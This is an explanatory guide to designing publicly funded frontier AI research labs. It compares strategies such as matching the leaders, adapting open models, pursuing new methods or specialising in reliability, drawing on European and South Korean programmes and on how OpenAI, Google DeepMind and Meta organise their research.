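# How to Design a Publicly Funded Frontier AI Research Lab

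## What a publicly funded frontier AI lab is

A publicly funded frontier AI lab, or public lab, is a research organisation that works on frontier AI and depends on government money or government computing power. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, which can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks across many subjects. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, make nearly all of these models today. A public lab can take many legal forms. A government may own it outright, share ownership with companies, or pay a university or a start-up to do the work. Without the public contribution, the lab's research would end or shrink to something quite different, so a company that wins an occasional grant is not a public lab.

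Some public labs aim to train a frontier model. Others look for methods that could improve the next generation of models or replace the current kind. The largest current example, the European Future AI Initiative, leans towards new methods. France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026. Libnanews reported plans for one non-profit lab with more than €1 billion of resources in its first phase, only part of it in cash (*Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*).

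### Computing centres, grant programmes and testing bodies

Governments fund several other things that resemble a public lab, but a government that mistakes one of them for a lab will not get a team that builds models.

A computing centre owns and runs machines, and outside users decide what to compute on them. Finance.ua's *ЄС витратить $449 млн на новий суперкомп’ютер для ШІ* reports that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, has a budget of €8.2 billion for 2021 to 2027 and a network of 12 supercomputers. The French cloud company OVHcloud did the first training of a model on one of them, Jupiter in Germany. It chose the model and designed the training, and Jupiter supplied the processors. The AI "gigafactories" that the European Commission sought bids for in 2026 follow the same pattern on a larger scale. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that up to €10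 billion of EU and national money will support as many as seven of them, open to businesses, universities and public authorities. A gigafactory could host a public lab's training runs, but it would not employ the researchers who plan them.

A grant programme pays many separate teams, each with its own employer, project and end date. The funder chooses among proposals, and nobody directs the teams as a whole. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who chair and co-lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, place the Commission's AI for Science initiative in this category. Their article *The European Commission is playing with words* calls it largely a bundle of calls under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding scheme. The Commission's RAISE scheme is looser. Companies and foundations, including Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, pledge help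 to scientists. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* lists computing capacity, access to models, software licences and training among the possible contributions. Such support works well for small experiments but poorly for a large training run, which needs many people to follow one plan on one schedule.

A government testing body examines models that other organisations built. The UK, the US, Japan and Canada founded AI safety institutes after the first international summits on the subject. The weak point of such bodies is their access to the models. The British think tank Chatham House argued in 2024 that a public institute without the most capable systems of its own would depend on companies for information about theirs, including details of data and design that the companies want to keep secret. A public lab can inspect every part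 of the models it trains, though those models may be weaker than the ones that most need testing.

The roles of real organisations overlap. A testing body may do original research, and a public lab will usually rent its processors from a computing centre. In most doubtful cases, an organisation is a public lab if it both decides what the next large training run will be and employs the people who carry it out.

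### How researchers make a frontier model

A model of this kind is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Making one involves small experiments, a large first training run (pretraining), further training that shapes the model's behaviour (post-training), and evaluation. These stages overlap.

Small experiments come first. A researcher with an idea, such as a different internal structure or a better way to filter the training text, trains one small model with the idea and one without it, and compares them. Researchers also train a series of models with increasing amounts of computing power, because a model's prediction error usually falls along a smooth curve. A common approximation is

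L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

where L is the error, C is the computing power spent on training, L₀ is the part of the error that no amount of computing removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs. The curve then gives a forecast for a run many times larger. It also shows why progress by size alone costs so much. If b is 0.3, halving the removable part of the error takes about ten times the computing power. An idea that looks good on a small model can lose its advantage further along the curve, so researchers test it again at several sizes before they trust it.

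Pretraining is the large training run, in which software feeds the model an enormous body of text, often with images and computer code, split into fragments. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. Thousands of processors do this in step for weeks or months. One faulty processor can hold up all the others, so engineers save the state of the run at intervals and restart from the last good copy after a failure. The team must choose the data, the model's structure and most of the settings before the run starts, because a serious mistake found halfway through can waste all the time and money already spent on it.

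A pretrained model can continue a text convincingly but does not reliably follow instructions until it has been post-trained. Engineers first train it on examples of good answers. They then let it attempt many tasks, have people or automatic checkers score the attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models acquire much of their skill at long reasoning and at using software tools in this stage. Post-training usually costs less than pretraining, although the gap has narrowed as developers have made more use of scored practice.

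Throughout this process, evaluators test the model on tasks kept out of the training data, look for dangerous abilities, and try to provoke failures. Their findings can change the post-training recipe within days, but fixing a flaw from pretraining may have to wait for the next model.

The stages differ greatly in how much computing power they use. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one AI processor (GPU) running for one hour. Pretraining a model on 10,000 GPUs for 60 days would use 14.4 million GPU-hours. An experiment on 64 GPUs for three days would use 4,608, so the pretraining run would use as much computing power as 3,125 such experiments.

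The lab therefore does two kinds of work. Pretraining and the engineering around it need a large coordinated team that commits to one approach and makes it work. This approach is the lab's main path, and it gets most of the staff and computing power. New ideas need exploratory teams, which are small groups that test approaches outside the main path. They work on small budgets and independently of each other, and the lab expects most of the ideas to fail. Constant changes of direction would ruin a large training run, and a large run can take the processors and people that exploratory teams need.

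### Why governments pay for one

European governments want a supply of advanced AI that neither the United States nor China can cut off. At the Paris summit in December 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that both countries had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year and that investment should go where dependence is riskiest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, wants more than a secure supply. He told Super Express, in *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, that the next breakthroughs should be made in Europe as well as used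 there.

A state that wants independence might fund a lab instead of relying on European companies because companies can be sold. *Sovereign Compute*, published in the newsletter aicentral, gives the example of Aleph Alpha, a prominent German AI company that the Canadian firm Cohere bought in April 2026, and argues that investors' need for an eventual sale works against any promise of national control. This is a fair point, but a government can protect itself by taking a stake in a company, and the Commission is preparing an equity fund that could invest in AI firms. A public lab that runs on American chips would still be exposed to American export policy, and AMD, an American processor maker, is a founding partner of the European Future AI Initiative. Independence also requires competitive models, because users will stay with foreign suppliers if the lab's models lag far behind.

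Some research also needs more resources than a university team has and is too far from commercial use for many investors, which is the reason the seven founding countries gave for their initiative. The argument is sound for certain lines of research but weak for AI as a whole, because investors have shown that they will pay for large models. The French company Mistral, for instance, reached a valuation of $13.7 billion in early 2026 and borrowed $830 million against a data centre with 13,800 Nvidia processors, according to aicentral. A government that relies on this argument should therefore be able to name the research that private investors neglect. The European initiative's candidates include models of how physical scenes change, new learning methods, and simulation.

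Governments and their advisers also say that public labs would build more trustworthy systems. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, made "building AI systems people can trust" the central task of a new European institution. The economic case is that companies undersupply some things that would benefit everyone. Chatham House's examples were tests of model robustness, auditing tools and data for detecting harmful bias. A public funder can also attach conditions. The winner of a recent EU prize for model-building had to commit to open science, compliance with the EU's AI Act and coverage of all 24 official EU languages. The main doubt is whether a separate institute is the best place for safety research. Chatham House reported the worry that its researchers would be further from the most advanced systems, and so less able to notice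 problems with them. It added that some risks appear only when people use a model for a particular purpose, which no laboratory can fully reproduce.

These reasons favor different designs. A lab meant to secure independence needs a working model soon, and so a strong main path. A lab meant to fill the gap left by investors needs exploratory teams, whose results may take years. Either kind of lab can also pursue trustworthiness, but that work takes staff and computing time that would otherwise go to capability. If the founders give all three reasons without ranking them, the lab's director will have to choose among them under pressure from the least patient funder.

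### What "CERN for AI" has meant

Much of the public argument about such labs has used the phrase "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone. According to GCSP, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a Geneva summit in 2017. The Simon Institute, a think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Their purposes include a public counterweight to the leading companies, an institute that tests models, shared computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) divided such proposals into five concepts and likewise found no consistent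 opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body.

Hoos and Irgens want a pan-European research centre that would act as a counterweight, free of control by industry or any one government, and restore Europe's capacity to develop AI itself. Pataki, Reddel and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, also called for a single EU effort to develop trustworthy, world-class models. Supporters of this version expect it to attract researchers who would otherwise join large technology companies. Of the four versions, it is the closest to a public lab as defined above.

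The testing version of the institute might build no models of its own. Chatham House described a body that could negotiate access to companies' systems, compare their safety, bias and robustness, and publish the tests. It would need the companies' cooperation, and they would have reason to be cautious, because a proper evaluation may require a copy of the model and every extra copy adds to the risk of theft.

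Von der Leyen applied the name to shared computing in Paris in February 2025. Her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* compared the planned gigafactories with CERN, which hosts the largest particle accelerator and lets scientists from around the world work on it together. Hoos and Irgens replied that the Commission had taken over a popular idea and changed its meaning, because a set of supercomputers has little in common with a laboratory that has its own mission and staff. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reported that when Swiss reporters asked whether Switzerland, CERN's host country, could take part, a Commission spokeswoman said the reference was symbolic.

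The joint model-building project is the most ambitious version. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed that many countries and companies pool their resources in a civilian project that would eventually become the leading developer of advanced AI. The partners would first build secure chips and data centres, then work out how to keep very capable systems safe, and only then scale up. Brundage argued that a project with a long lead can slow down when safety requires it, unlike companies in a close race. The Future of Life Institute (2024) described a similar project that would move frontier training into one facility, alongside an international agency to monitor everyone else's use of computing power. Such a project works only if the leading companies and their governments join, and they have the most to lose by joining. Brundage conceded that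 the idea lacked a detailed plan for matching corporate and national incentives.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed separate bodies rather than using a single label, including a collaborative to spread access to advanced AI and a joint project for safety research. Separating them helps with budgeting because different institutions need different resources. A testing institute needs evaluators and access agreements, but doesn't need to pretrain its own models. A shared computing centre needs power, buildings and fair rules for allocating time. A joint model-building project needs all of these, plus training runs as large as any in the world.

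### Four current arrangements

Some arrangements for publicly funding frontier AI research, or work that aims at it, concentrate the money much more than others. Besides the seven-country lab, they include a contest run by SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation; the Swiss AI Initiative, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL; and the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, whose only winner is EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn.

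| Arrangement | Example | What the public contribution supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single lab | European Future AI Initiative | One non-profit lab that hires researchers and chooses projects, using computing time from several countries |
| Contest between start-ups | SPRIND contest, Germany | Several young companies that compete for funding with different approaches |
| University consortium | Swiss AI Initiative | Academic teams that train open models on a national supercomputer |
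| Prize of computing time | EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge | One 400-billion-parameter model, with up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year |

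## Choosing between matching the leading labs and working on what they neglect

A government has to decide what the lab should try to build before it picks any of these arrangements. A public lab can train the same kind of model as the leading companies and try to stay close to them. It can adapt open models, whose parameters anyone may download, a few months after the leaders have moved on. It can develop architectures or learning methods that the leaders do not use. Or it can specialise in reliability and safety and accept a lower rank in general ability. All four goals require the same processors and staff, so a lab that pursues them all on one budget will probably do each badly.

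### Training the same kind of model as the leaders

Matching the leading labs is attractive mainly because the method already works. A lab can use the error curve from small runs to forecast what a large run will achieve before paying for it. The resulting general model can be adapted by hospitals, ministries and companies. Another attraction is control. The Korean columnist Yoo argued in *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy* that companies building on someone else's model remain bound by that developer's licence terms and priorities.

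*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues in detail for a joint attempt. Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative drafted it in November 2025 with 28 co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They argue that a mid-sized country with no frontier model of its own must either use foreign systems whose owners may cut it off, or limit its use of them and fall behind economically and militarily. They then rate four national strategies.

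| National strategy | Near the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed foreign models | Partly: several months behind, and the seller can restrict access | No | Yes at first, but dependence continues |
| Adopt open models | No: more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
| Back national champions | Partly: behind, with fragmented efforts | Partly: may need foreign owners | No: each country duplicates the infrastructure |
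| Form a multinational partnership | Yes, with pooled resources and well-chosen projects | Yes | Yes: members share the cost |

Martinet and co-authors adapted the first three rows from an earlier table by the Public AI Network and added the fourth. The comparison is biased toward the partnership because it is still a plan, while the first three rows cover things countries already do, whose disappointments are known. The co-authors concede in a note that multinational development of frontier AI has no direct precedent.

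Their economic argument is stronger. The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people will use it, so ten countries that each train a similar model together pay roughly ten times what one shared model would cost. Uljan Sharka, who runs Domyn, says in Money.bg's *Ferrari на изкуствения интелект* that training a top model takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users. A public lab that trains a model and leaves others to run it therefore avoids much of what a leading company spends.

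The partnership's members would share a large pretraining run and build their own versions on top of it. To do more than copy the leaders, they would also fund many small exploratory projects and a few larger ones that differ from each other, aimed at advances in areas such as reasoning, which may need new algorithms more than extra computing power. The proposal cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that a smaller spender can get close, since their models came near the frontier without reaching it. These examples are good evidence that the partnership could stay near the leaders, but weak evidence for the proposal's bolder hope of overtaking them, especially if a single model costs several billion dollars by 2028, as the proposal expects.

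### Following a few months behind with open models

A lab that follows the leaders downloads an open model, continues training it on local languages or specialist documents, post-trains it for its own users and tests the result. This avoids pretraining a model from scratch, which is the most expensive stage. Many users would hardly notice the difference from a leading model, since drafting letters or searching case files seldom requires the newest one.

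The best open models in late 2026 are some months behind the best closed ones. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, gives a rough measure of the gap. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reported in August 2026 that the best Korean model had scored 47, compared with 63 for the world's top model, and ranked sixth among open models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba dominate the open group, according to Money.bg, and most leading American systems are closed.

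Open models also offer some protection against a supplier that withdraws service, because nobody can withdraw a copy already stored on a government's own machines. CzechCrunch's *Bude mít Evropa svůj ChatGPT?* reported that the United States had restricted foreigners' access to the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. To manage the risk from China, Italy and Czechia have restricted remote use of DeepSeek's models but allow versions that run locally.

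The blueprint gives four arguments against this. Licences can forbid important uses, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military applications. Governments may stop the release of open models once these become dangerous enough. High training costs and low running costs favour a few winners, whose lead would then grow. Following the leaders also gets more expensive over time, because they reinvest their profits while the follower's whole economy works with older tools. Meanwhile, the follower's engineers lose skills that the country must later pay to rebuild.

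Licence restrictions vary by model, so a lab can choose one with looser terms. The cost argument relies on a poor comparison with American chipmaking, where rebuilding lost capacity took more than $500 billion over 20 years. A chip factory costs billions to replace, while an open model costs almost nothing to download. The threat to future releases deserves more attention, because if they stop, a lab that relies on them keeps its last model but cannot make the next one. Frederike points out in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* that a ban on open models by both Washington and Beijing is one uncertain step in a long chain of assumptions, so a government should insure against it without treating it as settled.

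As insurance, a lab can keep a small team that trains models from scratch. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes such work on European supercomputers, with models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. These are far too small to replace a leading model, but training them teaches engineers to prepare data, run scaling experiments and keep a long training run going, skills that a lab that only follows others would lack.

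A state may also find this route politically unacceptable. South Korea's national model contest dropped Naver Cloud, an early favourite, in January 2026 because its entry relied on components that others had trained. Yoo identified these as vision and audio encoders, which convert images and sound for the model, and linked them to Chinese organisations. Naver had met the basic performance criteria, but the government cared more about where the model came from.

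### Betting on a new kind of model

Other public funders believe that copying existing methods guarantees they will lose. Jano Costard, head of challenges at SPRIND, warned in SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) that a lab that copies what the leaders did five years ago ends up five years behind. Costard also said in *'We have no time to waste'* (Min, 2026) that "we cannot try to compete with today's Anthropic and their products". Jakob Foerster, who leads the British university lab BOLD, likewise said in the announcement by UKRI, the UK's public research funder, that Britain could not win by trying to outspend the largest companies on data and computing power.

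The scaling formula shows why. If two labs use the same method, the ratio of their removable errors is

(C_leader / C_public)^b

where C_leader and C_public are the amounts of computing power each spends on training. With b at 0.3, a public lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power has about twice the removable error, and one with a hundredth has about four times as much. Better engineering can narrow the gap only if the leader's engineers do not find the same improvements. A method that achieves the same result with a tenth of the computing power, on the other hand, would cancel a tenfold disadvantage. SPRIND accordingly asked applicants for at least a tenfold improvement in one essential measure, such as data efficiency, energy use or the ability to learn continuously. SPRIND's *1st stage of the Challenge* excludes incremental improvements to existing architectures.

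If the leading labs apply the new method to their larger machines, the ratio goes back to what it was. A public lab keeps an advantage only if it holds the method back, moves faster than its rivals, or works on problems where they are slow to follow. These labs are unlikely to choose secrecy. BOLD has a mandate for open science, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*, and Libnanews reported the same ambition for the European Future AI Initiative. Openness is no problem if the founders mainly want better science, but if they want independence, they will need a way to turn discoveries into working systems before richer competitors do.

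Investors have also become interested in new approaches. SPRIND names three companies, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence, that have shown billion-dollar funding rounds are possible in Europe. Johannes Otterbach, who helped start SPRIND's contest, concludes that Europe needs thirty such bets. One could also conclude from these rounds that the state should leave this field to investors. A public lab should choose approaches that are too slow, too open or too far from a product for those companies.

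The leading labs may also find the next method themselves, since they have far more people and processors for experiments. Even a good idea can take years to prove useful at scale. Meanwhile, a lab working on neglected methods will have no general model to offer the ministries that fund it.

### Specialising in reliability and safety

Banks, hospitals and manufacturers want to know how often a system fails before they let it act on its own. The blueprint argues that the leading companies serve this demand poorly, and that countries with strong data protection and courts could act as trusted suppliers. A public lab also has no shareholders pressing for early sales. The claim about the market is plausible, but the legal advantages are not exclusive to a public lab, because a foreign company that keeps its data in Europe and accepts European law can offer customers many of the same protections.

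This goal needs less computing power. For a buyer to be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one task in 1,000, the model must complete about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble the buyer's intended work. Running them costs little compared with pretraining. The main expense is finding experts who can write realistic tasks and recognise subtle mistakes. The lab can do much of this work on open models and begin within months.

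Results from South Korea suggest that a model with a middling general score can do well on one aspect of reliability. OhmyNews reported that LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.0 ranked ninth worldwide on a test of how well models avoid false answers, although its general score was no higher than 47. Ninth place is not high enough to count as a speciality, and a model can raise its score on such tests by declining to answer more often.

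Under this option, researchers may be too far from the most advanced systems to see their newest failures, which is the weakness Chatham House identified for a separate safety institute. Open models only partly solve this problem. Some flaws also come from pretraining, and researchers can study those properly only if they can change the training data and retrain the model. A safety lab therefore needs either its own medium-sized training runs or an agreement with a company that does larger ones.

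### What the European and Korean programmes have shown so far

The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which gives its winner EuroHPC computing time for a model of at least 400 billion parameters, is a modest attempt to match the leaders. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the call for proposals of 13 February, asked for a model that would outperform the best systems on a range of tasks. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* adds that a company had to lead each bid and applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters.

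On 19 June the Commission chose the EUROPA consortium (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn's partners in the consortium include two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation. 葉 (2026), in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, reported in October that the team plans to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027. By then Domyn had trained and released Domyn Edge, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, using the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy.

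The prize included no cash, so Domyn has had to find money elsewhere. CzechCrunch reported that the company raised $1.1 billion, nine-tenths of it debt, for a computer of about 6,000 chips that it is building with Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi group G42. If EUROPA does well, private borrowing and a foreign partner may deserve as much credit as the public computing time. The entry rule of 400 billion parameters is also flawed. A model can meet it without a correspondingly large training run, because the Commission encouraged designs that use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text. Sharka names two further obstacles, too little investment and the difficulty of persuading European companies to use European systems. The consortium has not yet produced a model to compare with the target.

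South Korea launched its contest in June 2025 and has judged two rounds of models, giving government-owned processors to the companies that survived each cut. 세계일보's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다* reports that the original goal was 95% of the performance of the best model released in the previous six months. Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in the first round, while LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. The start-up Motif Technologies later filled a vacant place.

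The ministry announced the results of the second round on 18 August 2026. According to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026), the four teams averaged 22.5 points out of 40 (56%) on benchmarks, 28.8 out of 35 (82%) from experts and 17.6 out of 25 (70%) from users. A different team came first in each category. Motif's model had a general score of 47, the highest for any country outside the United States and China. The ministry still eliminated Motif for weaker usability and practical application, although the programme had begun with a target for raw performance.

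That model still scored only about 75% of the top model's 63 points. An index score is a rough measure of performance, but 95% of 63 would have been about 60. In August the ministry said the gap had narrowed from 19 points to 16 since the first round. In October its vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* that the gap had widened since April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a funder that switches between measures like this cannot easily tell whether its programme is working.

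The government changed course. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) described a separate frontier programme intended to compete with the leading Chinese open models. It would have 4.7 trillion won of public equity and 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors, and would require matching private money. Ryu said companies in the existing contest had told the ministry that it would have to pool resources to compete at the frontier. Support in that contest came to about 1,000 processors per team in the second half of 2026. An official in 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, valued each team's six-month allocation at 40 billion won, or roughly $30 million.

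Ministers first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two eventual winners. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that they chose an open call instead to avoid favouring particular companies (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). The old contest continues with more emphasis on industrial use, and the final two teams should be known in February 2027. Experts in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (The Korea Times, 2026) worry that the two programmes will duplicate each other, and one recommended upgrading existing models. The 2027 budget that parliament passed on 2 December includes 4.6 trillion won for processors, data infrastructure and training people (The Korea Times, 2026, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*).

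The Korean record gives some support to both diagnoses. Small teams with modest public help passed the main European and Canadian models on the index, so a public programme that uses existing methods does not always fail. But they did not get near the leaders, and the government responded by giving one project about ten times as many processors. This fits the blueprint's argument for pooling and Costard's warning about the cost of trying to catch up. New methods have had no comparable test, because SPRIND's ten teams started only in July 2026.

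### Whether to build such a lab at all

Critics of sovereign models, as Yoo summarises them, say that national labs would waste money. By the time a country finishes its own model, the leaders have moved on to systems that use tools and work autonomously, and basic models have become cheap commodities. Korean ministers revised their target after little more than a year, which gives this argument some support. Yoo replies that basic models are still necessary, though no longer sufficient, and that building them keeps a country's options open.

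The blueprint also argues that if the lab falls behind, its members would still gain researchers, good datasets, shared infrastructure and officials who understand the technology. It adds that if progress in AI stalls, coordinating the partners will have cost little, and the infrastructure will still serve national priorities. These are real benefits, but a government could buy most of them more cheaply through grants, data projects and training. The blueprint itself says that only frontier-competitive models would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, so independence is not a reason to fund a lab that trails by generations.

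In criticising *Europe 2031*, Frederike points to the cost of acting on a mistaken belief. The scenario, written by investors, AI researchers and think-tank staff, urges Europe to secure access to frontier models through a vast programme of data centres with American cloud companies. A public lab is a different proposal, but a government funding one could also commit billions on the mistaken assumption that AI will transform the economy within years. It can limit this risk by releasing the money in stages.

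Another objection is that one more developer would add to a dangerous race. This is hard to reconcile with the first complaint, because a lab that trails by generations puts little pressure on other developers. But it can still add to the danger. People with harmful aims can use a capable open model, whoever trained it, and publishing a more efficient method helps the companies with the most processors go faster. The race objection therefore applies especially to new methods, even though their supporters often present them as an alternative to the race.

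The blueprint responds that a responsible public project would attract scarce researchers and so push companies to raise their own standards. This could happen, but no public lab has yet drawn away enough leading researchers to test it. Brundage argues that a project with a long lead could slow down without losing its lead, but that does not help a lab that starts behind. Work on reliability adds least to the race, though it too can make models easier to sell.

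### Questions to answer before choosing

The founders should answer a few questions in writing before they recruit a director, since the director's background will otherwise settle the matter.

| Question | Answer that favours each option |
|---|---|
| What would users lose if foreign suppliers cut them off? | Mostly routine services: follow with open models. Abilities that only the newest models have: train models like the leaders'. |
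| How many successive models will the budget cover? | Several: matching the leaders is possible. One or none: follow, or choose new methods or reliability. |
| How long can the funders wait for something to show? | Five years or more: new methods. A year or two: follow, or work on reliability. |
| Would it count as success if a foreign company used the lab's results first? | Yes: new methods or safety research. No: the lab needs its own working models. |
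| Can named users describe the failures that keep them from using AI? | Yes, in detail: reliability. No: test demand before specialising. |

Each choice has its own early signs of trouble. A lab that tries to match the leaders is in difficulty if it keeps lowering its target or changing the measure, as Korea did. A follower should worry when its staff can no longer explain how the model they adapt was made, or when new releases have tighter licences. A lab that pursues new methods should worry if more and more of its projects are small improvements on ordinary language models. A reliability lab is in trouble if it spends most of its time on models that its intended users have already replaced.

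## How leading AI companies organise research, and what a public lab can copy

Whichever goal the founders choose, they will want to know how leading AI companies organise their staff. OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek have each had to divide people and processors between long-term research and the next large model. Announcements and research papers show what these companies changed about their organisation and when. Most accounts of why they made the changes, and how the changes affected daily work, come from current and former staff, who may have a grievance or a stake in a rival.

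### OpenAI: from many small projects to one large one

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit research lab with no main research direction. Its early releases included a toolkit for training game-playing programs, a bot for the video game Dota 2 and a robotic hand. John Schulman, a co-founder, recalled in a 2025 interview that people mostly worked in groups of one to three on projects that would become a paper or a blog post. The first GPT model, released in June 2018, also came from a small group, with four authors on its paper.

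The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 had 31 authors. By then, OpenAI's researchers had measured how steadily language models improve with more computing power. OpenAI had also set up a company that could take investors' money, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI later closed its robotics team, and Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, blamed a shortage of training data.

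OpenAI began with a wide search across small projects, one of which became the large project. A public lab that starts with a single large project is relying on the result of someone else's search. That is reasonable if the lab wants to match the leaders, but much less so if it wants a new method.

Some of the search continued inside the larger company. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote that researchers still started many projects on their own initiative, and that three or four prototypes of the coding tool Codex existed before the company picked one to launch. But Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher, said when he left in January 2026 that he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. By then Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models and pushed the company into an emergency effort to defend ChatGPT, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines,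 and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's next major goal is to build a model that can itself do AI research by March 2028.

### Google DeepMind: two research groups become one

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Much of its best-known work came from project teams with a specific goal, such as beating a champion at the board game Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. These teams had dozens of members. The 2016 paper on the Go program had 20 authors, and the 2021 paper on the protein system AlphaFold had 34.

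Google had another research group in California, Google Brain, whose researchers helped invent the transformer, the structure behind today's language models. Both groups were building large language models when Google merged them in April 2023 into what Google DeepMind calls a single, focused team. Jeff Dean, then a senior leader of Google's AI research, has recalled arguing in a one-page memo that it was foolish to split processors, people and ideas between competing models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, likened the merger to combining Stanford and MIT, in a remark replayed on the podcast *Does Google even want to win at AI?* (2026).

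The benefits were slow to appear. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at a non-profit institute, argued in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that Google took longer than its main rivals to find an arrangement that worked, after reorganisations and muddled launches. In June 2025 Google gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's technology chief, the additional role of chief AI architect, reporting to Pichai (Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025)). Gemini 3 took the lead late that year.

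The merged lab then fell behind. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 but missed that date and a later one in July. By August its strongest released model ranked below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on the Artificial Analysis index. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected coding abilities, and one said it had been preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. An employee gave the same explanation in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Google conceded that it had to improve at coding, so this account is fairly well supported. Staff also said that power was moving from London to California, which Google denied.

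In August, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of the lab. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app together, according to the memos in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro in September and released Gemini 4 Argon in October, as Sky News Arabia's *ينفذ مهام معقدة ومتعددة الخطوات.. الكشف عن "جيميناي 4 آرغون* reported. Google had said before the August changes that Gemini 4 was already in training, so those changes may not explain its release.

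The merger ended a costly duplication. It also put the main line of research under one leadership, so when that leadership misjudged the importance of coding, all of it went in the wrong direction.

### Meta: a research lab apart from the products

Meta, then called Facebook, founded its research lab FAIR in 2013 under the scientist Yann LeCun. FAIR published openly and chose most of its own problems, while other teams built AI into the company's products. In February 2023 a FAIR team of 14 released LLaMA, a language model that became the starting point for much open work. The same month, Meta created a separate generative AI group close to its products, and this group took over the later Llama models. Two members of the LLaMA team left within months to help found Mistral.

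Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta delayed the largest version. It then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and put all its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By August 2025 the division had four parts: a small group for the main model, FAIR, a products group and an infrastructure group. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs across every part except the main-model group. LeCun left soon afterwards to start AMI Labs, one of the three well-funded companies that SPRIND names.

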